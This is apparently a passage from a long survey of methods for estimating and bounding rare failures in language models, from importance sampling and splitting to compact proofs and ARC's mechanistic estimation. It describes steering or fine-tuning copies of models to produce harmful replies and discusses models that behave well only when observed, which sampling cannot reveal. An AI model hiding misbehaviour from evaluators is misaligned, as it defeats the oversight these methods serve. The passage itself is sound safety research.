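A one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps, each with a probability of 0.1. Estimating 0.1 from 1,000 independent samples gives a relative error of √(0.9/100), or 9.5%. The squares of the errors add, so the relative error after six steps is √(6 × 0.009), or about 23%. This takes 6,000 samples, whereas plain sampling needs about 18 million for the same accuracy.

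The 23% figure assumes ideal conditions. In practice, many prompts at each step descend from the same few ancestors and resemble each other, which increases the error. Producing each new prompt may also take several runs of the model. Splitting doesn't help if the score does not rise before the failure, as with a chatbot that misbehaves only after one exact password.

### Rare next tokens in small models

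*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) sets out the problem of estimating how often a language model produces a rare output, and tests methods against known rates. Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers and generated random prompts of 21 to 34 tokens, such as English words or fragments of Python code, mostly by drawing each token independently. Each method had to estimate how often a given token would be the model's top choice for the next one. They measured the true rates with 4.3 billion runs, picked tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method only about 65,000 runs.

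Two of the methods use importance sampling on the prompts. One estimates how much each possible token at each position would raise the target token's score, and draws the helpful tokens more often. It treats every position separately, so it can miss a target that appears only when, for instance, the last two tokens are the same. The other changes a prompt one token at a time in a random walk that favours high scores for the target, so it can find such combinations. The position-by-position method did better on the one-layer model, and the random walk did better on the four-layer model.

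Both methods have to find prompts that produce the target. Wu and Hilton point out that this can be hopeless even when the probability is easy to estimate. For example, SHA-256 turns any text into a code of 256 binary digits. Nobody knows how to find a text with a given code, but the codes behave as if they were random, so the chance of getting any particular one is about 1 in 2^256.

Their *quadratic logit decomposition* works with the models' internal representations instead of searching for prompts. Just before these models score the possible next tokens, they represent the text so far as a list of 512 numbers. The method records this list for 65,536 random prompts and splits each list into a part *a*, which lies along one direction that matters for the target token, and a remainder *b*. It then pairs every *a* with every *b*, which gives 4.3 billion artificial lists, and counts how many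 would produce the target.

This counting is valid only if *a* and *b* are independent. The method chooses them to be uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. For example, if *a* is far from zero only when *b* is close to zero, the two can be uncorrelated, but the method will create pairs in which both are far from zero. No prompt produces such pairs, so the estimate may be far too high. More samples do not fix this. When Wu and Hilton greatly increased the number of samples, the accuracy levelled off and stayed below that of importance sampling.

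Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by *r* − ln *r* − 1, where *r* is the true probability divided by the estimate, so a perfect estimate scores 0. On the four-layer model, the random walk averaged 1.48, the decomposition 2.16, and the best single guess for all tokens 2.62. An estimate 11 times too high or nearly 4 times too low would score 1.48, so even the best method was imprecise. These scores also make the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which a tester with a real model would not have.

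Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, dropped this adjustment. Without it, the importance-sampling methods often estimated zero for the rarest tokens because they had found no prompt that produced them. Parulekar and Liu's own method, published in July, applies splitting to the lists of 512 numbers instead of the prompts. It scores each list by the target token's lead over the highest-ranked other token, which is negative until the target ranks first. To keep the lists realistic, the method fits a distribution to those that ordinary prompts produce and favours changes that are likely under that distribution.

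The best estimator depended on how heavily underestimates were penalised. When Parulekar and Liu penalised errors in both directions about equally, splitting came first on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the decomposition on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the decomposition beat splitting, because it tends to overestimate. Wu and Hilton's formula also penalises underestimates more, giving a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. A developer checking for a catastrophic failure before release might prefer the decomposition because it is less likely to underestimate the risk. A team deciding which of a hundred rare failures to investigate first would be better off with splitting.

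A method that tends to overestimate does not provide an upper bound, since its next estimate could be too low. A weakness of splitting is that it can reach lists of numbers that no text produces. Even the "true" probabilities are uncertain for rare tokens, because a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative error of about 48%.

### Rare replies to a fixed prompt

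At temperatures above zero, a model can also fail on a prompt that it nearly always handles well. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always picked the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

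Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the replies to estimate such rates with fewer samples. They make a less safe version of the model by adding a fixed list of numbers, calculated from the average difference between harmful and harmless examples, to its internal values. They then weight each reply from the altered model by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful reply with probabilities of 10^−9 and 10^−6 therefore counts for a thousandth. The weight of a long reply is the product of many such ratios, one for each token, so the weights can vary wildly. One remedy is to have the altered model write only the opening and the original write the rest, so that the later tokens do not affect the weight.

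Estimates from 1,000 replies per request mostly agreed with those from plain sampling of 10,000. But this comparison left out requests for which plain sampling had found no harmful reply, so it provides little evidence of the method's accuracy at rates far below 1 in 10,000, and some estimates were as low as 5 × 10^−12. The results also showed that one prompt can be a poor guide to similar ones. For one request, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated rate of harmful replies was zero, but it was 14% for the worst of 25 harmless-looking rewordings.

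Yang, Mittal and colleagues went further in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (September 2026) by training a copy of the model to fail. This requires no examples of the failure, which may be too rare to collect. Training needs a signal before the first failure occurs, so the tester supplies a *surrogate*, a quantity that rises smoothly as the failure becomes more likely. For an agent that might gain extra permissions and then delete data, the surrogate could be the probability of writing the delete command. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original.

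The penalty matters because a copy that fails often can still be a poor guide. Yang and colleagues derive a formula for the error that, for *N* replies, amounts to

squared relative error = (1 − *r* + *D*)/(*rN*)

where *r* is the share of the copy's replies that fail. *D* is zero if the copy produces the different kinds of failure in the same proportions as the original, and grows as the proportions diverge. Suppose the original fails in two equally common ways, while half of the copy's replies fail, 99% of them in one way. *D* is then about 24, and 1,000 replies give an error of 22%, compared with 3% if the copy had kept the proportions equal.

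Yang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters, mostly by estimating how often replies contain a given token. For these events, they could find the true rate accurately even if the token never appeared, by adding up the probabilities the model gave it at each step of ordinary replies. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method needed on average less than 1/800 of the computation of plain sampling, including the computation used to train the copy. On GPT-2, 95% of estimates from 128 replies were typically within a factor of 16 of the true rate.

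These events are much simpler than deleting a database, and each had a well-suited surrogate. If a surrogate does not account for one kind of failure, the copy may never produce it, and the tester will see no sign that anything is missing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot use the observed weights to certify coverage of unobserved failures.

### Commercial models that reveal only their replies

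Steering or retraining a model requires its weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) instead applies splitting to prompts, which requires only the model's replies. Prompts are hard to change by small amounts, so the method starts from 200 random numbers and turns them into 40 tokens using a fixed rule built from a separate model's embeddings. The tester can then change the numbers slightly to get a related prompt.

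For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the method set thresholds at 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. Of the last 1,000 prompts, 33.5% produced replies of at least 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 evaluations. Plain sampling would have produced about one reply of that length in the same number of evaluations.

The estimate applies to strings of tokens that hardly any user would type, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. Replacing the separate model that supplies the embeddings changed some models' estimates by up to a factor of 100. So Eshra and colleagues present the figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as failure rates in use. They checked the estimates against plain sampling in four cases, all with failures common enough for it to find.

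### Forecasts from the worst prompts

Estimates for individual prompts can also help predict the highest failure rate among the prompts a model will receive once it has many users. If one prompt in 10,000 has a failure rate above some level, the chance that at least one of *n* prompts does is 1 − 0.9999^*n*, which is 99% for 50,000 prompts. But a test set of 1,000 prompts probably contains no such prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) addresses this with *extreme value theory*, the statistics of unusually large values, which fits a curve to the worst cases in a sample and extends it to estimate rarer ones.

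Suppose that out of 1,000 test prompts, 100 have a failure rate above 10^−6, 10 above 10^−5 and one above 10^−4. If the pattern continues, one prompt in a million will have a failure rate above 10%. But it would also give one prompt in 100 million a failure rate above 1,000%, which is impossible, so the pattern must stop holding at some point, and the sample does not show where.

According to Angell and colleagues, Jones and colleagues found that estimating each prompt's failure rate by sampling took too much computation, so they used the probability of one fixed, hand-written reply instead. Angell and colleagues replaced this stand-in with their own estimates of the failure rate. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random, and their predictions from 30% of them were accurate for the worst cases in the rest. However, each request had 25 rewordings, so nearly every request must have appeared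 in both parts. The test therefore shows that the forecasts work for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than forecasting failures on new kinds of request.

### Proving that harm is possible

None of these estimates comes with a guaranteed limit on its error, but importance sampling can give a guaranteed lower limit on the failure rate. Its estimate is never negative and is right on average, so it is 20 or more times the true rate in at most 5% of runs. So if the tester chooses the altered model before drawing the replies, a twentieth of the estimate is a valid lower limit with 95% confidence. No similar argument gives an upper limit, as the Welsh messages illustrate.

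Nazeri and colleagues prove lower bounds that do not depend on chance. Like BEAVER, their method searches the tree of possible replies to one prompt, which branches at every token, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful replies it finds. It repeatedly extends the most promising unfinished reply, judged by the reply's probability and by how closely the model's internal values match a "harmful" direction calculated from 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies. If the direction is wrong, the search wastes computation, but the total is still a valid lower bound because it counts only harmful replies the search has found.

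In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for dangerous information and counted a reply as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. Each method could generate 1,000 tokens, enough for around 70 ordinary replies at temperature 1.0. None of the sampled replies was harmful, so the Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the rate of harmful replies started at zero.

| Temperature | Range from sampling (95% confidence) | Proven lower bound |
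|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.038 | 4 × 10^−19 |
| 0.6 | 0 to 0.047 | 8 × 10^−8 |
| 0.8 | 0 to 0.049 | 6 × 10^−7 |
| 1.0 | 0 to 0.052 | 4 × 10^−7 |

At temperature 1.0, the true rate could be anywhere from 4 × 10^−7 to about 0.05, a more than 100,000-fold range. The bounds also depend partly on how well the search went, so the lower figure at 1.0 than at 0.8 does not mean the model was safer at 1.0. The search considered only the 10 most likely tokens at each step. If the program rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, as is normal for this kind of sampling, the bounds apply only to a model that samples with the same restriction.

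Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful replies they found that the model cannot be certified as safe, but whether that follows depends on what "safe" means. A model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every possible reply some probability, so its chance of producing a harmful one is never zero. The lower bound of 4 × 10^−7 rules out a rate below one in ten million, but not a rate below one in a million. For another prompt and model, the proven lower bound was 3.6 × 10^−34. At that rate, a model that had written a billion replies a second since the Big Bang would probably not have produced a harmful one.

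Even a lower bound of zero does not establish safety. The search returned zero for that other model at temperature 0.2 because it found no harmful reply, but a longer search might have found one.

### Model checking the tree of replies

*Model checking* methods examine every state that a system can reach. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies them to a pruned version of the same tree. At each step, the tool keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a chosen share, such as 90%, or their number reaches a set limit. The user supplies a program that scores each text, for instance by counting male and female terms. A model checker then computes the probability that a condition on the score eventually becomes true, or that it stays true throughout.

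Nazeri and colleagues' search focuses on replies expected to be harmful, whereas this tool covers the likely replies systematically and can check more varied properties. Its results are exact, but only for the pruned tree. All the tokens it drops at a step lead to a single end state, which stands for every reply it has not examined. If each step keeps 90% of the probability, ten steps keep 0.9^10, or 35%. Even if biased text had probability zero in the pruned tree, its true probability could therefore be as high as 65%. Counting the end states as violations, as BEAVER does with unexplored replies, would give a sound upper bound for the model itself.

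Such a bound is too loose for rare failures. To certify a rate below one in a million for 100-token replies, the tool could drop tokens with a total probability of only about 10^−8 at each step. Even if keeping two tokens per step were enough, the tree would contain 2^100 replies, or about 10^30.

### Upper bounds on rare failures

A search can prove harm more easily than safety because, under Nazeri and colleagues' definition, a reply that has become harmful stays harmful whatever follows. The search can therefore count all continuations of a harmful reply at once, but it has to keep following a reply that is harmless so far, since that reply could turn harmful at the next token.

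Sampling from an altered model does not remove the difficulty either. An altered model that makes some replies more common must make others less common, and if the failures are among those others, it is less likely than the original to reveal them. For long replies, where no single reply has much probability, a tester who knows nothing about where the failures lie therefore cannot use *N* failure-free samples from any altered model to support an upper limit on the failure probability much below 3/*N*, which plain sampling already achieves.

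A useful upper bound on the probability of a rare failure needs this extra knowledge, and the knowledge must be proven for the bound to be sound. One possibility is a proof that, after a given harmless opening, the chance of the model's output turning harmful is below some small number. A search could then stop following that opening and add the small number to its upper bound. It is not known whether anyone can prove such limits for a large language model, or whether they would be tight enough to certify a failure rate of one in a million.

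## Using the network's internal structure to shorten proofs and improve estimates

The extra knowledge that upper bounds need could come from the algorithm inside the network. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out from a trained network's weights how it computes its answers. Someone who knows this can write a proof without checking many of the cases individually, much as the argument about insertion sort doesn't require checking individual lists.

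### A network that finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 very small transformers, trained from different random starting weights to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no feed-forward units. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

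The researchers wanted to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy over all these inputs. Each of their *compact proofs* consists of a program that calculates a number from a network's weights, and a mathematical argument that, for any network with the same architecture, this number never exceeds the true accuracy. People write the argument only once, so the length of the proof is in effect the program's running time. The program could find the exact accuracy by trying every input, but that is slow. It could also return zero instantly every time, but that bound would be useless because accuracy is never below zero.

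To find something in between, Gross and colleagues worked out what the networks had learned. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, and each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4. With the input 20, 19, 19, 19, the 20 gets 53% of the attention, and with 20, 18, 18, 18 it gets 80%. The head then copies the numbers it attends to, in proportion to their weights, so the largest usually ends up with the highest score. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The last number also has a small effect on the output through a direct path around the attention head. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and all four numbers are that small in only one input in 7,000.

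### From brute force to the shortest proof

The first shortcut relies on attention being a weighted average. To cover the input 50, 12, 31, 40, the proof checks simpler inputs that contain only the largest number, the last number and copies of at most one other, such as 50, 12, 12, 40 and 50, 31, 31, 40. If the network is right on all the simpler inputs made from the original numbers, it must be right on the original, because a mixture of 12 and 31 cannot distort the output more than the worse of the two would alone. The proof assumes the worst order each time, which leaves fewer than 200,000 combinations to check. It takes about four million times fewer operations than trying every input, and certifies an accuracy of 95.3% on average.

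The computation this proof needs still grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. This is manageable for 64 numbers, but for a language model with 100,000 tokens the cube is 10^15, while the square is only 10^10. Reducing the growth to the square means the proof can't cover every combination of three numbers separately. Gross and colleagues therefore grouped all numbers well below the largest and assumed that the most harmful member of the group was always present.

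They also had to bound separately some quantities that vary together, which loses accuracy for the same reason that interval bounds do. Suppose a score is the sum of *y* and −*y* + *z*, where *y* lies between 0 and 10 and *z* between −0.1 and 0.1. Minimising each part separately gives −10.1, but moving −*y* into the first part beforehand cancels the *y* terms and gives −0.1. Regrouping terms this way raised the certified accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

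| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, with simplified attention scores and direct path | 2^21 | 61.0% |
| The same, with the cheapest limits on what the simplification leaves out | 2^21 | 28.3% |

The computation needed for the last proof grows most slowly as the networks get larger, although the proof saves none at this size. Its result of 28.3% is weak, since a network that always repeated the first of the four numbers would be right 25.8% of the time. Gross and colleagues could not find a much shorter way to check the copying step, so every proof still multiplies that step's matrices in full.

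Sampling would be more useful than these proofs to someone using the networks. A tester would typically see about eight mistakes in 10,000 random inputs, which supports a claim of at least 99.8% accuracy with 95% confidence. The proofs are more useful as a test of the interpretation. Among networks that Gross and colleagues analysed with the same type of proof, those whose attention scores matched the simplified description more closely tended to get higher bounds. An interpretation that sounds convincing but leaves out much of what the network does will give a poor bound.

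Gross and colleagues also checked the approach on 604 networks with other input lengths. Gross and other researchers later wrote compact proofs for networks with one hidden layer that had learned another toy task, combining permutations of five objects.

### Structureless errors

An interpretation always leaves something out, and a proof has to account for the worst-case effect of whatever is missing. In these networks, one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, explains almost all of the table of attention scores. The network computes this table by multiplying several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

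They call such errors *structureless* because they look like noise, and no known pattern explains why they mostly cancel. Suppose a calculation adds 10,000 errors of 0.001, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The total is typically about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't use the signs has to allow for 10. Each further layer can multiply the excess, which is also why bound propagation gives such loose limits for deep networks. A program could find the actual total by multiplying out the matrices, but the proof was meant to avoid that computation.

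More interpretability research may not help. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists for why the errors do not build up. They suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with assumptions about what typically happens, but the result would no longer be a proof.

### Estimating from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, has made this its main programme. It wants *mechanistic estimates*, which are computed from a network's weights and should be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC intends to use them to estimate the probability of a catastrophe too rare for sampling to find, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

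The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, from November 2025, gives a simple example. Suppose a detector calls an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold together with probability 10^−18. A tester would need about 10^18 samples to see this happen once, but only a few million to roughly estimate the probability of each condition. But if the conditions have a common cause and always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate that assumes independence.

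### The matching sampling principle

If a tester runs a network on *N* random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is *V*/*N*, where *V* is the variance of the output. ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that, for every network architecture, some mechanistic estimator can do at least as well in about the same time. The estimator G receives the weights θ and an explanation π of the network's structure, which may be about as long as the weights. Its error must satisfy

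E_*c*[(G(θ, π, *c*, *N*) − E_*x*[M_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ E_*c*[Var_*x*(M_θ(*c*, *x*))]/*N*

Here M_θ is the network, E is an average and Var is a variance. The network's input has two random parts, *c* and *x*, and the estimator has to predict the average output over *x* for a given *c*. For a chatbot, *c* might be the topic of a question and *x* its wording. If *x* were the only input, the explanation could simply contain the answer, but because *c* varies, the explanation has to help with many values of *c* that nobody knew in advance.

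The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from June 2026, offers the rule that an estimate must never rest on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network outputs 0 or 1 on each of 2^30 inputs, and the explanation of its behaviour gives no reason to expect anything but 0. If the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 ones and still use 0 for every other input, giving an estimate of 100/2^30.

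If the network always outputs 1, this estimate is very inaccurate. ARC replies that there would then be a short reason for that behaviour, and a good explanation would include it. The rule is meant for models that behave well whenever they are observed, because their good behaviour on tested inputs is poor evidence of how they behave on other inputs.

The argument for the principle is that large deviations from the expected value have causes. For example, a simple calculation might predict that a logic circuit with 100 input bits has an average output of 0.5 when the true average is 0.49. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. One possible cause is that parts of the circuit share inputs. The expression "(*a* and *b*) and (*b* and *c*)" is true for 1/8 of inputs, but a calculation that treats the two brackets as independent gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Including the shared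 *b* in the explanation can correct this error. Alternatively, the output may depend on only ten of the bits and happen to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. If the explanation lists those ten bits, the estimator can try every combination, which takes about a tenth as many runs as sampling.

These examples make the principle plausible, but both causes are easy to describe. The principle also has to hold for whatever structure training creates in a network with a trillion weights.

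### What a counterexample would look like

A counterexample would be an architecture for which sampling estimates the average output well, but no explanation of the permitted length lets a mechanistic estimator do as well. Nobody can prove that such a case exists until "mechanistic" is defined. If researchers fail to find an explanation, they may just not have looked hard enough.

ARC relies on the idea that every surprising mathematical fact has a reason not much longer than the statement of the fact. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended a series of critical posts by David Matolcsi, who had left ARC that January. Matolcsi worries that the Hadamard conjecture, a short statement about square tables of 1s and −1s, may be an exception. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, but ARC's researchers could find no simple reason why it should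 be.

ARC also tried to find a version of the principle that doesn't use the word "mechanistic". *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger conjecture, that a mechanistic estimator can always be slightly more accurate than sampling. The squared errors from sampling with one, two, three and more samples are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which have an infinite sum. The conjecture was that there is always a mechanistic estimator whose squared errors have a finite sum. If that were true, AI systems would have had a precise goal, to search for estimators with a finite sum, and might have found mechanistic ones that way.

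ARC found estimators of this kind for several problems, such as estimating what share of true-or-false assignments satisfy a random logical formula. Then, after about six months of work, an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture, which ARC checked in the proof checker Lean. The counterexample disproves a version of the conjecture that measures computation by how often the estimator reads the problem's random data. The version about computing time is very likely false but has not been disproved.

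The result is consistent with the matching sampling principle, which requires an estimator only to equal sampling. Hilton and colleagues regard the result as a small setback for the principle and a larger one for the hope of a simple formal substitute. Another weakness of the substitute is that *quasi-Monte Carlo* methods, which spread their samples evenly, often beat random sampling by the same measure without being mechanistic.

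### Wide random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) is the clearest success so far. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a plain network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Here each layer has *n* units and all the weights are random. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network over inputs drawn from a bell curve.

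The average output of a single ReLU unit is easy to calculate. If its input follows a standard normal distribution, the average is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, whereas an estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. Averages for units in later layers are harder to calculate because their inputs are weighted sums of many earlier outputs. In a wide network, these sums are only nearly normally distributed, and they are correlated with each other.

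The method, *cumulant propagation*, keeps track of these complications with numbers called *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants of a layer are the averages of its units, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure departures from a bell curve and are zero if there are none. The algorithm starts from the known cumulants of the input and works through the network:

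1. At each set of weights, it calculates the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the previous layer.
2. At each layer of ReLUs, it replaces the ReLU with a polynomial that fits it closely where values are likely to fall, and uses this to approximate the cumulants of the outputs.
3. At the end, it returns the first-order cumulants, which are the estimated averages.

The method never runs an input through the network. The user chooses *K*, the highest order of cumulant to track, and the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*^*K* as the network's width *n* increases. Cumulants that involve the same unit more than once do not shrink with width as the others do, so they need corrections. When Wu and colleagues left these out, the error stopped falling as the width increased.

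Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach an expected squared error of ε², and each run takes about *n*² operations, so the total is about *n*²/ε² operations. Wu and colleagues proved that the basic version of their algorithm matches this total up to a constant factor. A version that stores the cumulants more compactly needs only about *n*/ε² operations when ε² is at most about 1/*n*². The proofs assume a fixed number of layers and polynomial activations instead of ReLUs, and they average the error over random weights.

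The experiments used ReLU networks. At a width of 256, sampling needed around 1,000 times as many arithmetic operations as the best versions of the method to reach the same accuracy with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as many with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. The advantage in running time is smaller than the advantage in operation counts, because minor operations take up most of the time in the current code.

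The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLUs with units that output 1 if their input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output became a probability. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method had a typical error below 30% for events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000. That many samples would almost always include no such event. Wu and Hilton tested language-model estimators on trained networks, for which no method this accurate is available.

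### Where the method stops working

Safety estimates are needed for trained networks, since random networks do nothing useful. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) compares the programme to a proof by induction, in which random networks are part of the base case and trained networks are the much harder inductive step. ARC has also matched sampling on several other problems, again without learned parameters, and *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) brings these under one method. Even for random networks, it is unknown whether mechanistic estimates can match sampling as the depth grows, or in a narrow network when the permitted error becomes very small.

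Cumulant propagation ignores high-order cumulants because they are small when the weights are random, but training could make them large. In November 2025, ARC reported partial progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights is trained. The explanation supplies tables of coefficients that describe the network as a polynomial, and the estimator must add up an infinite series. ARC could approximate the series by brute force when the hidden layer was vastly wider than the input, but was still looking for a method for more moderate widths.

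Someone who receives only a finished network may also be unable to find its structure by studying the weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no fast method can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying them would be no better than testing the network. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. It expects this to take about as much computation as the training itself.

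An outside auditor would then need the training record as well as the weights. The auditor would also have to trust the explanation, because ARC does not require that the estimator can check it. Requiring a check might multiply the estimator's running time by the number of weights, which would be far too slow for a large model. A mechanistic estimate is therefore not a certificate in the usual sense, even if it is very accurate. Matolcsi also points out that a company may keep building on an old base model whose training nobody monitored. ARC might then have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

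### Facts that have no explanation inside the network

Matolcsi's main objection concerns what an explanation should explain, since nobody had a rule for deciding which facts it may accept as given. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because people wrote those words together, and studying the weights won't reveal a deeper reason. An explanation has to accept such facts as given. But if it may also accept as given that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, it won't reveal a model that does so only to avoid suspicion.

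A search for explanations could also pursue ones that have no bearing on what the model does. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might spend its effort rediscovering Newton's theory. Matolcsi expected ARC to fail on these questions and put the chance of the full programme succeeding at close to zero, while ARC's researchers usually put it at 10 to 20%.

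ARC's position in 2026 is bolder and easier to test. Explanations may no longer take any fact about a pure computation as given. For example, an estimator should be able to work out how much losing a queen reduces one chess program's chance of beating another, more accurately than by playing the games. Unimportant details no longer take up space in the explanation, because the estimator can work them out when it has more computing time. Only facts about the outside world can be accepted without explanation, and simple ones are preferable. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, whereas the claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model.

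ARC also argues that it is safe to learn about the world from samples, because nothing has optimised the world to deceive us, while training may have optimised a model to do so. This distinction is reasonable when the inputs are ordinary users' questions, but weaker when some come from attackers, who choose them to deceive.

The reply answers the objection about where to draw the line, but it requires explaining everything a network computes. ARC admits that it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of using a network's structure to improve an estimate. It has also spent little time on real data, though it now considers that problem a series of well-defined technical questions.

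### Complete accounts of large models

Compact proofs depend on people understanding the network, and the most experienced interpretability teams have become less ambitious about this. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand fully how its models work, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour that their output does not mention (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

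These decisions are only partly evidence that full understanding is out of reach. Lindsey also cites urgency, because recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and have been involved in real incidents that needed investigation. A text translation of a model's internal activity that is sometimes wrong can still help an investigation, but a proof cannot use it.

Some researchers have become more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model made sense, but 99 to 100% did after ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data. If the hypothesis is right, it would help people find the main algorithm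 in a large model, but a compact proof would also need limits on everything the neuron descriptions leave out. In the four-number networks, the description was nearly complete, yet what it left out was enough to ruin the shortest proofs.

ARC's explanations are meant for an algorithm to read and may be as long as the network's weights, so people do not need to understand the network. But ARC needs a method for finding these explanations, and so far has none for a network with several trained layers. It is not yet known whether either approach can work for a trained language model. A useful next test would be a small network trained on a fully specified task, such as a board game, where no real-world data would complicate the explanation. ARC writes that good toy examples would be a huge win, and that continued failure to produce them would be "a huge red flag".

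## Checking an agent's plans and outputs against a specification

A developer who cannot explain how a model works can still check its outputs. A separate, much simpler program, the checker, accepts or rejects each answer, piece of code or planned action, while the model itself stays unverified. If the checker is sound, its verdict holds however the model arrived at the output.

### Answers that carry their own proof

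*Program Correctness through Self-Certification* describes programs that on every run produce a result and evidence that a validator can check. The program can be complicated and full of bugs, because only the validator has to be right, and a validator is usually short enough for people to verify by ordinary methods.

A validator can check a sorted list faster if the sorting program reports where each item came from. Without that report, the validator can confirm the order in one pass, but confirming that the list holds the same items as the original takes about as much work as sorting it again. Suppose the program turns 30, 10, 20 into 10, 20, 30 and reports the positions 2, 3, 1. The validator looks up each position in the original list, confirms that the item matches, and ticks the position off. If a faulty program returns 10, 10, 30 with the positions 2, 2, 1, the list is in order and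 every item matches, but the validator rejects it because position 2 appears twice. The validator can also reject a correctly sorted list if the program reports the wrong positions.

The approach is most useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 3,127 takes sixteen divisions if you try each prime number in turn, up to 53. Checking the answer, 53 × 59, takes one multiplication. No published method can factor a 600-digit product of two primes of similar length in a practical time on existing computers, but a laptop can check a proposed pair in a fraction of a second.

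Some answers need much longer evidence. For example, many satisfiability solvers can produce a proof that a problem has no solution, and a checker inspects that proof one step at a time.

Other validators make random choices and are right only with high probability. Manuel Blum and co-authors developed checkers of this kind in a series of papers from 1988 on. Suppose a program outputs *C* as the product of two large square tables of numbers, *A* and *B*. The validator picks a random list *r* of 0s and 1s and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes far less work than multiplying the tables. A wrong *C* passes at most half the time, so its chance of passing 20 rounds, each with a new *r*, is below one in a million. This probability comes from the validator's random choices, so the guarantee holds for every input and does not depend on a sample of prompts.

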